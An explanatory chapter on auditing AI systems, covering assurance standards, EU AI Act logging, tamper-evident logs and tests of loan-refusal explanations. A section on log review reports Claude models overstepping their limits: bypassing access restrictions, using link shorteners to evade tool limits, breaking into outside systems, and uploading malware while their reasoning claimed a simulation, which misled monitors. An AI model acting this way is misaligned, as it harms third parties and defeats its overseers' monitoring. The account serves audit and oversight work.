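Suppose the auditor checks 299 decisions and finds four with no log entry. The observed failure rate is 1.3%, and with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 3%, so the bank is inside its 5% limit. The auditor still has to find out why the four entries are missing. If a server timed out, they are ordinary errors. If all four come from one branch whose manager had turned off logging, the auditor should investigate that branch and probably the manager's other permissions. A missing entry makes a loan decision hard to check, but doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

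The auditor then shows the bank a draft. If the bank says that two of the four letters were test letters to employees, the auditor verifies this and corrects the count. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have such chances to respond at fixed points in the process, with their objections recorded and, where appropriate, included in the final report. A company may legitimately correct facts but not bargain over the conclusion, though the two can be hard to tell apart. Desai describes a developer who disputes a serious security finding or pushes to narrow its scope, and argues that the evaluator must be able to stand behind the evidence.

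ISAE 3000 provides for four kinds of conclusion:

- unmodified: the claim holds in all material respects
- qualified: the claim holds "except for" a particular matter, such as the records of one branch
- adverse: the claim is wrong in a way that is both material and widespread
- disclaimer: the auditor couldn't get enough evidence, and the possible effect is too widespread for a qualified conclusion.

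The report also has to identify the criteria, summarise the work and state any significant limits on what anyone could measure. Brundage and colleagues would also have it state what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. They suggest that, if the company publishes only a summary, the auditor attest that the summary is fair.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors can do very different amounts of work before issuing an unmodified conclusion. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion in positive form: "In our opinion, the bank logged its loan decisions in all material respects."

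In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work, perhaps asking staff more questions, using smaller samples and doing little or no testing of controls. The conclusion is worded negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the bank failed to log its decisions." An auditor who notices something suspicious must investigate until it is clear whether the claim is materially wrong. The report must also state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. Many readers will probably still miss the difference and assume that nothing is wrong because the auditor found nothing wrong.

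Neither level corresponds to a fixed percentage. The 95% in the sampling formula accounts only for the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample, not the risk that the auditor chose the wrong test or overlooked a forged entry.

A single report can give separate conclusions at different levels of assurance, which would suit an audit of AI transparency. The auditor could give reasonable assurance on the bank's log, where the tests are fairly mechanical, and limited assurance on the explanations in the bank's letters. If the auditor had too little evidence even for limited assurance, they should give no conclusion on the explanations.

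### Four levels for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to the companies that build the most capable models. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. Their cost estimates are very loose, and their dates are forecasts made in January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it could still miss | Feasible? |
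|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal information; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; safety documents; sample logs; staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Forecast for early to mid-2026 |
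| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; all relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Not when proposed; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Not when proposed; perhaps late 2027 |

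After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor could report no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could confirm that the company's own test results can be reproduced and that the company followed its release procedure. The auditor also checks that the model examined is the one customers use. An AAL-3 auditor could rule out secret training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is for cases where the company may be actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it could one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

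The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-1 is a low bar because the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and the proposal concedes that some other professions would not call this an audit. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed large investments soon after January 2026, so they are best read as the earliest plausible dates.

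These levels concern safety and security, so even an AAL-4 report on the language model's developer would not show that the bank's letters gave the true reasons.

### When a conclusion expires

ISAE 3000 does not require auditors to keep testing after the date of the report, but they must respond if they later learn of facts that would have changed the report. A finding about January to June therefore does not cover a scoring model that the bank installs in July.

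A system's behaviour can change even if its model doesn't. Brundage and colleagues use "configuration drift" to mean changes in the software around the model, such as new instructions, a looser filter or access to another database. If the bank's engineers rewrite the letter generator's instructions, the same model may start to produce different reasons for the same refusals.

They propose checking each thing as often as it changes. Management and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new model or a serious incident should trigger an extra review. Software should monitor settings and behaviour continuously. For the bank, this could mean a yearly review of who may edit the log, a fresh sample after each new scoring model, and a nightly count that alerts the auditor whenever letters and log entries don't match.

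To withdraw a conclusion when its conditions no longer hold, someone also has to decide which changes are material, and there is no consensus on how big a change in an AI system must be to count. The bank would rarely have a valid conclusion if every small update cancelled it, but if only a new model did, the conclusion would still stand after the instructions were rewritten.

AIUC-1's quarterly retests are a simpler form of repeated checking. According to Schellman, testers put an AI agent through thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. The standard also changes every quarter, according to Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation to audit against it. Both firms sell this work. For a product that changes every week, quarterly testing is much better than yearly testing, but a fault can still go undetected for nearly three months.

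### The form-filling objection

Once the criteria are well known, companies can meet them without changing much else, and auditors can check them as a formality. The Center for Democracy and Technology's example of the New York hiring law suggests that a legal duty to audit may achieve little.

Brundage and colleagues accept the danger and give two reasons for it. One is Goodhart's law, the observation that people who have to meet a target will work on the target instead of what it was meant to measure. The other is that standards usually take years to update, while AI changes within months. They propose keeping the goals fixed and letting the methods change. For example, a standard could require companies to tell refused applicants the real reason for the refusal. Each auditor would choose how to test this and keep the test cases private so that the company could not prepare for them. An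 oversight body would inspect the audits and could have a second auditor repeat some of them with the same access.

This reply is good, but it depends heavily on the oversight body. Brundage and colleagues themselves note that loose standards let companies look for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion and let auditors skimp on the work. Without inspections, a flexible audit may be worse than a rigid one, because outsiders can at least see whether an auditor followed a checklist.

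How much the objection matters also depends on what is being audited. Matching 24,000 letters to 24,000 log entries is clerical work, and a checklist is a good way to do it. The objection is more serious for explanations, because an auditor who only checks that every refusal letter contains a reason would pass the bank's letters even if every reason were false.

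## Auditing logs

Matching letters to log entries shows only that the entries exist. An auditor must also check whether the entries contain enough to reconstruct a decision, whether anyone has altered them and whether anyone reads them. The EU's AI Act is vague about what an entry should contain, and the two technical standards meant to make it more specific are still drafts.

### What the AI Act requires

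Article 12's duty to build in the automatic recording of events covers a high-risk system's whole lifetime, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The events must be relevant to any of three purposes, which the legal information service Better Regulation reproduces in full:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects its legal compliance or its intended purpose
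- helping the provider to monitor the system after selling it
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists the purposes that logs must serve, and explaining a decision to the person it affects is not one of them. An auditor could still argue that a credit-scoring system needs a full record of every decision, because the article requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. The software company could argue that a much smaller record is enough.

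The Act specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a German engineering association that sells advice on the subject, lists them: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor can check each item on this list, but there is no such list for the bank's scoring model.

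Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, with the exception for banks described earlier. Article 26 also comes closest to a duty to read the logs. According to the compliance guide Agent Liability EU, deployers must monitor the system, report serious incidents and suspend use if they discover a risk.

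When each company keeps only the logs "under their control", the record of a single refusal can be split between several companies. The bank may hold the employee's confirmation, the software company the score, and a third firm the request to the language model that wrote the letter. An auditor should find out who holds each part before choosing cases, because the bank can't hand over another firm's records.

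### Two unfinished standards

prEN 18229-1 is a European draft written for the AI Act, and ISO/IEC 24970 is an international draft on logging in AI systems generally. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes the division of labour: the international text supplies the technical foundations, and the European text builds on them and links them to the Act. If the EU's Official Journal cites the European standard, providers that follow it will benefit from a presumption that they comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

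In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out to national standards bodies for comment, so neither was final. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, listed both as under development. The standards tracker StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also shows ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft.

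The catalogue entry for CEN's prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, only six months before the logging duties start for stand-alone high-risk systems. To save time, the European standards bodies decided in 2025 that they could skip the final vote on AI standards that do well at the comment stage. They would then address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). An auditor in 2028 may therefore be using a standard with faults that reviewers pointed out in 2026.

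#### Events and traceability levels in prEN 18229-1

The European draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and also counts an expected change that doesn't happen. If the bank's system sends a refusal before an employee has confirmed it, the missing confirmation is an event. This definition is demanding because software usually records what happened, and developers have to add checks to detect missing steps.

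The provider has to decide which events to log based on the system's risks, and keep reassessing that choice. The draft groups events into those that help to analyse hazardous situations, those that may indicate a substantial modification, and those that the provider or the deployer needs for monitoring. CEN's examples include changes in prediction accuracy, data quality and security status.

The provider must also decide how much traceability the system's purpose requires, then answer a series of questions about each hazardous situation. One question is whether the harm would be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until someone can discover the harm and attribute it. If a system misses a tumour on a scan, that could take years.

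It is less clear how this applies to loans. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, including economic interference, so a score that discriminates by ethnic origin would qualify. The harm from a refused loan may be irreversible, since a later loan won't bring back a flat that the applicant lost to another buyer. An auditor would want to see the software company's written answer and reasoning on whether the harm is irreversible.

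Under the draft's narrow definition of traceability, logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this requirement without showing why an applicant scored 540.

#### Log entries in ISO/IEC 24970

The 2025 text of the international draft, listed in the European catalogue as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes the typical parts of a log entry: the time, the source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity rating. An entry can be triggered by ordinary operation (such as a user's request or a software error), by automated monitoring (such as when a model's accuracy drifts or its inputs fall outside the range it was designed for), or by people overseeing the system. According to VDE, the log should also record what the system did after an error,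 including retries, fallbacks and whether it notified the user.

The required documentation may help an auditor more than any of this. The provider has to justify its choice of events, the accuracy of its timestamps, and any limits it set for privacy or storage reasons. It also has to specify what happens when something fails, for example when the log's memory is full. An auditor can test each of these claims. If the provider states that the scoring system stops when it can't write to the log, the auditor can fill the storage of a test copy and see whether it stops.

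The draft is less strict about integrity. It says the organisation "shall" identify its requirements for protecting the log's integrity, but it lists checks for tampering among the things that logging "can" include, which in standards marks a possibility, not a requirement. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a log built to this text would reveal a changed entry. The European draft has a separate clause on log protection, listed in the contents of the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

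### What a useful record contains

A loan-scoring system makes one decision at a time, so its record can be short. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, so it needs a much longer record. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software to fetch a web page, run a command or submit a form. The table lists what an auditor would need to reconstruct a case, which is more than the legal minimum.

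| Part of the record | Loan-scoring system | Agent that uses tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A label that leads to an archived copy | The same, for every model involved |
| Input | Each value as it stood at the time | Instructions, the user's request, and everything the agent read along the way |
| Settings | The cut-off of 600 and any extra rules | Permissions, network access, spending limits |
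| Output | The score and the letter's full text | The final answer and each intermediate step |
| Tool calls | Queries to a credit bureau, with the replies | Every command, form and web request, with its content, real destination and result |
| Approvals | Who confirmed the refusal, and when | Who or what allowed each sensitive action |
| Human overrides | The original outcome, the new one, and the reason | Stops, corrections and changes to permissions |

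Inputs are easy to log incorrectly. To save space, the bank might log only a customer number and assume that staff can look up the rest. A year later, the customer database shows that the applicant has lived at her address for 14 months, but on the day of the decision it was two months, which lowered her score.

Auditors can use records of approvals and overrides to check whether people actually review the system's decisions. Suppose one employee confirmed 2,000 refusals in a row, spending about three seconds on each. No single entry would look wrong, but together they would be good evidence that nobody was reviewing the scores.

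For agents, the settings matter because the instructions may be false. In four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and they did, with serious results described below. Someone who read only the instructions in those records would have concluded that the models could not have affected anything outside the test.

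### Rebuilding past cases

Financial auditors recalculate old transactions, compare records from different sources and look for altered entries. The same tests work on AI logs, although the AI Act does not require the bank to hire an outsider to run them.

In a reconstruction test, the auditor picks past decisions and tries to rebuild them from the records alone. The auditor must choose them because the bank would naturally offer cases that can be rebuilt. A set of 30 could include the oldest decision still on file, a few from before and after a model update, some overrides and some that led to complaints. One member of the audit team gets the log and the archived models, but not the letters, and works out what the system decided, what data it used and who approved the decision. A colleague then compares the answers with the letters.

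If 24 of 30 hand-picked cases match the log, four lack a model version and two produce a different score, the two mismatches are the worse finding. Anyone who looks can see the four gaps, but the mismatches mean that either the log or the archive is wrong, and the other 24 cases may have matched partly by luck. The auditor would need a random sample, not hand-picked cases, to estimate how common such faults are.

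An auditor can check a scoring model by rerunning it, because the same data should produce the same score every time. A language model may word a letter differently on each run, and its developer may have withdrawn the old version, so the log has to include the letter itself. If an agent browsed the web, the log also has to include copies of the pages it loaded, because the live pages will have changed.

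An investigator with a full record can also run experiments from it. After the four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's researchers restarted models from chosen points in the transcripts, edited the evidence and watched whether the models' actions changed. When they made it clearer to one model, Claude Mythos 5, that it was on the real internet, its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July the company had stated, based largely on the model's recorded reasoning, that Claude appeared to believe its targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that claim in September after these experiments. Even a complete record can contain untruthful reasoning, and an auditor who has only the reasoning can't tell whether it is truthful.

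### Comparing the log with an independent record

A completeness test needs a second record that the people who run the log don't control. The firm that supplies the bank's language model charges for each request, so its invoices are a good candidate. Suppose it billed the bank for 10,000 requests between January and mid-March, and the log has 9,940 entries for the same period. At least 60 requests, or 0.6%, are then missing from the log.

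The true number of missing requests could be higher. If the log also contains 40 duplicate entries, 100 requests are missing. The auditor should therefore match individual request numbers instead of comparing totals, and should also seek an explanation for any log entry without a billed request.

A log and the supplier's bill can differ for innocent reasons. The supplier may have billed a retry after a timeout, or counted a request made just before midnight on the last day of the month in a different month.

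The second record is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the log. An invoice from another company is strong evidence, but a report that the software company produces from the same database as the log provides almost no evidence, because whatever removed an entry from the log may also have removed it from the report. For an agent, the best comparison may be the visit records kept by the servers it contacted.

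If no second record exists, the auditor can create one by submitting 50 invented applications under numbers that only the audit team knows, then looking for them in the log. This shows whether logging works at the time of the test, but not whether it worked earlier.

### Detecting altered entries

The auditor first finds out who can change or delete entries and compares the current log with old backups. These checks work on any system, but an administrator who can alter the log can often alter the backups too, so cryptography gives the auditor a stronger test.

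#### Hash chains

A hash function, H, turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, a tiny change to the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes.

A hash chain uses this to tie each entry to all the earlier ones:

1. The system starts with a fixed value, h₀.
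2. When it writes the first entry, e₁, it joins h₀ and e₁ end to end and calculates the hash of the result, h₁.
3. For the second entry it joins h₁ and e₂ and calculates h₂, and so on for every new entry.

In general,

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

where ‖ means "joined to". Suppose the log has 24,000 entries and someone later changes the score in entry 7,000 from 540 to 590. The hash h₇₀₀₀ no longer fits, and neither does any hash after it. An auditor who recalculates the chain finds the first mismatch at entry 7,000.

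However, someone who alters the log can also recalculate the chain. An ordinary laptop can replace the last 17,001 hashes in less than a second, producing a false log that is internally consistent. So a hash chain is of little use against an insider unless someone outside the company holds a copy of an original hash from after the altered entry. An auditor also can't tell from the chain that someone has deleted the last hundred entries unless an outsider knows where it ended.

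#### Outside time-stamping

A bank can make tampering with its hash-chained log detectable by sending the latest hash to an outside time-stamping service every night. The service adds the date and time and signs the result. The bank sends only 32 bytes, which reveal nothing about customers. If somebody rewrites entry 7,000 a month later and recalculates the chain, it will no longer match the signed hash.

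A hash chain protects log entries only once the hash is sent outside the organisation. With nightly time-stamps, an employee can change an entry at four in the afternoon and recalculate the chain before midnight without leaving a mismatch. Hourly time-stamps would leave less time for such changes at little cost.

Storage that nobody can overwrite prevents changes to logs instead of revealing them. *Immutable Logging*, an online guide to complying with Article 12, recommends a setting in Amazon's cloud storage that stops anyone from altering or deleting a file for a fixed period. An auditor can check the setting in minutes by trying to delete a test file.

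#### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the end of a hash chain, the auditor also needs every later entry. That is slow for a large log and exposes other customers' data. A Merkle tree avoids both problems.

The system calculates a hash for each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and calculates the hash of each pair. A million entries give 500,000 hashes at the next level, then 250,000, and so on. After 20 rounds, which are enough for up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, a single hash remains, called the root. The bank has the root time-stamped.

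To prove that the applicant's entry is in the log, the bank supplies the entry and 20 hashes, one from each level. The auditor calculates the hash of the applicant's entry, combines it with the neighbouring hash, combines the result with the neighbour one level up, and so on to the top. If the final hash equals the time-stamped root, the entry was in the log at that time and hasn't changed since. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes and contain no readable data about anyone else.

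A similar short proof can show that Friday's log contains all of Monday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. An auditor who collects a root every week can therefore check a year's history without storing any of the log.

#### Events that nobody recorded

Hash chains and Merkle trees show whether a log entry has changed since an outside party received the hash. They can't show whether the entry was true when written, or whether the system logged every event. If a faulty connection leaves 60 of 10,000 letters unlogged, the other 9,940 entries still form a valid chain and a valid tree.

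A company can therefore truthfully advertise a "tamper-proof audit trail" that is missing many events. An auditor with time for only one of the two tests should probably choose completeness, because leaving an event out takes less skill than forging an entry and often happens by accident.

### Finding out whether anyone reads the log

A log that nobody reads can help an investigator after a problem occurs, but it can't help anyone prevent one. To test whether a company uses its log, the auditor can take 20 alerts from the past six months and check when the software raised each one, when a person opened it, what that person decided and whether anything changed. With management's consent, the auditor can also plant a harmless warning sign, such as a burst of identical applications, and time the response. A policy that requires weekly reviews is weak evidence that they take place if the access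 records show that nobody has opened the log for months.

Anthropic's disclosures show that even a well-staffed company with good records can be late to read them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published in October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour the company found in tests and everyday internal work. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the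 company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The shortened links show why an agent's log needs to record the real destination of each request. If the log contains only the short link, a reader can't tell which site the agent visited, and software that searches for forbidden addresses won't find them. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't compare its account with the websites' own records, but an auditor with confidential access could.

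The evidence that logs are read late comes from the more serious cybersecurity cases, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. The search missed some transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and they included a fourth incident, which dated from January.

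Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

These logs would have done well in a reconstruction test, since researchers could restart a model partway through its task months later, but they failed the test of use. The fourth incident surfaced because an outside body was about to look. Preparing for an audit forces a company to establish what records it has, and here that exposed a gap in the company's own search. METR's agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should let it check whether the wider search missed anything.

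Automated readers help, but they also make mistakes. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The filter used in some of its products would have blocked two of the three incidents. New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model uploaded malicious software to a public repository and 15 systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. An auditor should ask what the monitoring software reads, because a monitor that checks actions and destinations is less likely to be misled than one that relies on the model's commentary.

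Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a system that ends a test and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gains internet access. An auditor could test this claim with a planted event.

### Privacy, cost and deletion

The bank has good reasons not to log everything and keep it indefinitely, even though an auditor would like it to. Its log holds applicants' incomes, debts and addresses, which a thief could use. An agent's log can be even riskier to keep, since it may contain passwords and private emails that the agent came across while working.

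Technical measures can resolve most of this conflict. The log can identify applicants by application number, with the names in a separate file, so that the auditor can match letters to entries without browsing the finances of people outside the sample. Software can remove passwords before it writes an entry. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft requires third parties who receive the data to have permission, store it securely and delete it when it is no longer needed. Auditors, however, usually want to keep evidence for years in case someone challenges their opinion. They could keep the hashes and test results, and leave the personal data with the bank.

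Deletion can also conflict with hash chains, because removing an expired entry from the chain breaks it. The usual solution is to store the entry separately with a long random number and put only their combined hash in the chain. When the entry expires, the bank deletes it and the random number. The chain can still be verified, and without the random number nobody can recover the entry by guessing likely incomes and comparing hashes.

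Storage costs are trivial for the bank. At 10 kilobytes per decision, six months of loan records take up 240 megabytes, less than many phone apps. For an agent developer, reading the logs is a bigger burden than storing them. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about 4,000 working years to read 481 million transcripts, and more than 75 to read only the 9.2 million flagged ones. CEN's text of the ISO/IEC draft also warns that logging can slow a system down, and that developers often can't know what is worth recording until the system is running. These concerns are a fair argument against logging every intermediate calculation, but they give developers little reason to leave out the model version.

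The hardest limit to work around is how long logs are kept. An employer that screens job applicants with an AI system and keeps logs for only the six-month minimum will have deleted half of the year's records by the time of an annual audit. A rejected applicant who learns after eight months that others had the same experience may find that the relevant logs are gone. Anthropic's January incident came to light in August, so a strict six-month deletion rule would have erased the evidence by then.

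Keeping full log entries for years would expose far more people than it helped. It would be better to keep a short record of each entry for several years, with the model version, the score, the approval and a hash of the full entry, and to delete the full entry sooner unless someone complains or an investigation begins. The auditor would then visit at least twice a year, before the first full entries are deleted.

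## Auditing explanations of individual decisions

With a good log, an auditor can rerun the refused applicant's case and get the same score of 540. But that doesn't show whether her debts, the reason given in the letter, contributed much to the score. To judge the letter, the auditor needs to know what the bank was required to tell her and then test whether the stated reason was true.

### The duties to explain

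Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading ruling on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. But the information Dun & Bradstreet then gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

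The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However, the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

The Austrian court had also asked whether the customer must receive enough information to check the explanation herself. Its expert wanted her to have the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The explanation must be true, but the Court's answer does not require the company to give her enough information to check it, so she may have to rely on others to do so. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to the data protection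 authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and the bank would point out that an employee confirmed the refusal. That may not help it much, because in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An auditor would therefore want to know how often employees overrule the score.

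The AI Act adds a right against the deployer, here the bank. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers nearly all stand-alone high-risk uses, including credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect. That seems too pessimistic for this loan, because Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

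It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the 2026 amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III to December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and a client alert, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), notes that provisions the amendment did not postpone have applied since 2 August 2026. On that reading, the applicant already has the right to an explanation. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until those rules apply. Until this is settled, an auditor should state which reading the audit report uses.

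American lenders have a more specific duty. Under Regulation B, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule, a lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons, usually in an "adverse action notice". The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, though more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender combines a score with human judgement, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed.

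The commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. That phrase probably wouldn't be enough under the GDPR, so an auditor can't apply a conclusion from one jurisdiction to the other.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including a circular on refusal notices for decisions by complex algorithms, and announced that it would reduce its enforcement (Federal Register, 2025). The duty to give these notices remains in Regulation B and its commentary. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes that took effect in July 2026, none of which concerns these notices.

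### How a reason gets into the letter

The simplest method is to read the reason for a decision directly from the model. If the bank scores applicants with a table of points, anyone can see where an applicant lost the most points. If it uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, the explanation is the applicant's path through the questions. The auditor mainly has to check that the letter names the right line or branch.

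For more complex models, lenders can use feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the result. A tool called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, gets the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model then serves as the explanation. SHAP, another common tool, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. One version starts from a reference applicant and switches the inputs, one at a time, to the real applicant's values:

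contribution of an input = average, over all possible orders, of (score after switching it − score before switching it)

A third method is the counterfactual explanation, such as "Had your income been €2,500 a month, we would have approved the loan." It is easy to understand and test. However, several such statements may be true of the same refusal, and the bank chooses which one to send. A language model's explanation of its own output needs different tests.

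With attribution, the choice of reference applicant can change the stated reason. Suppose the bank's model adds up points, and the auditor compares the applicant's 540 with two other people:

| Input | Points behind someone who just passes, at 600 | Points behind a strong applicant, at 675 |
|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 45 | 50 |
| Income | 10 | 70 |
| Debts | 5 | 15 |

The main reason for the refusal is the applicant's short stay at her address in the first comparison and her income in the second, and the arithmetic is correct in both. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the cut-off, because a refusal notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. The first method in the CFPB's commentary does roughly this by using the averages of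 applicants at or just above the passing score. The second uses the averages of all applicants. An auditor should therefore agree on the reference with the bank before running any tests.

Shapley values can also hide an important reason when inputs interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to a risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the enquiries. Correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

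### Changing the stated reason

The most direct test is to change the input given as the reason for a decision and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose the bank tells many applicants in its letters that it refused them because of their income and would have approved the loan at €2,500 a month. The auditor draws 200 of these letters at random and reruns each case unchanged to confirm that the system still refuses it. The auditor then raises the income to €2,500, recalculates anything that depends on it, such as the ratio of debt to income, and leaves the other inputs unchanged. In this example, 140 of the 200 refusals become approvals.

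The other 60 letters contain a false statement, since those applicants would have failed at €2,500 too. Allowing for sampling error, the share of true statements among all such letters is probably between 63% and 76%, which is too low to pass under any sensible tolerance.

If the letters had only called income the "main reason", the 60 would be harder to interpret. Income could be an applicant's biggest shortfall without being the only one, so a higher income might add 45 points and still leave the applicant 15 short. Or the model might subtract points if either debts or income is poor, so an applicant with both problems would gain nothing by fixing one. The auditor would have to examine the 60 individually before calling any of them false.

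A higher income helps nearly every applicant, so raising it may also reverse refusals that had other causes. This makes the 140 reversals weaker evidence that the bank gave the right reason. To check how much weaker, the auditor can take 200 refusals that the bank attributed to something else and raise those applicants' incomes by similar amounts. If 130 of them (65%) also reverse, the original 140 reversals are very little evidence for the bank's explanation, but if only 20 do, they are considerable evidence.

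The 70% also does not show whether inputs that the auditor did not change affected the decisions. The model might require €2,500 from applicants in one district and €2,000 from similar applicants in another. All 140 refusals would still reverse, and what each letter stated would be accurate, but people in the first district would never learn that their address had raised the threshold.

Researchers also run the test in reverse, keeping only the stated reason and making everything else unremarkable. If the refusal stands, the reason was sufficient. The two tests can disagree. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with high debts or a very short stay at their address, and the applicant has both. Removing her debts doesn't reverse the refusal, so the letter fails the first test. The bank would still refuse her if her debts were the only thing against her, so the letter passes the second. Shanklin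 and colleagues prove that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the explanation's purpose must justify the choice of measure. The first test is the right one for a letter that tells people what would have changed the decision.

### Comparing cases and methods

Similar applicants should get similar reasons. The auditor can compare the letters sent to pairs of applicants with nearly the same data, or run the explanation tool 20 times on one case. LIME alters copies of the case at random, so a second run may produce a different main reason, and the applicant's letter would then depend partly on chance. Two similar people can still correctly get different reasons if a small difference puts one of them over a real threshold. Consistent reasons can also be wrong, since a bank could blame debts in every letter even if debts never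 caused the decision.

The auditor can also check the stated reason against the applicant's file. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen job applicants, tested whether the models' reasons were consistent with each candidate's CV. This kind of check catches a letter that cites debts the applicant doesn't have, but according to the study, it does not establish that the reason reflects what the model computed.

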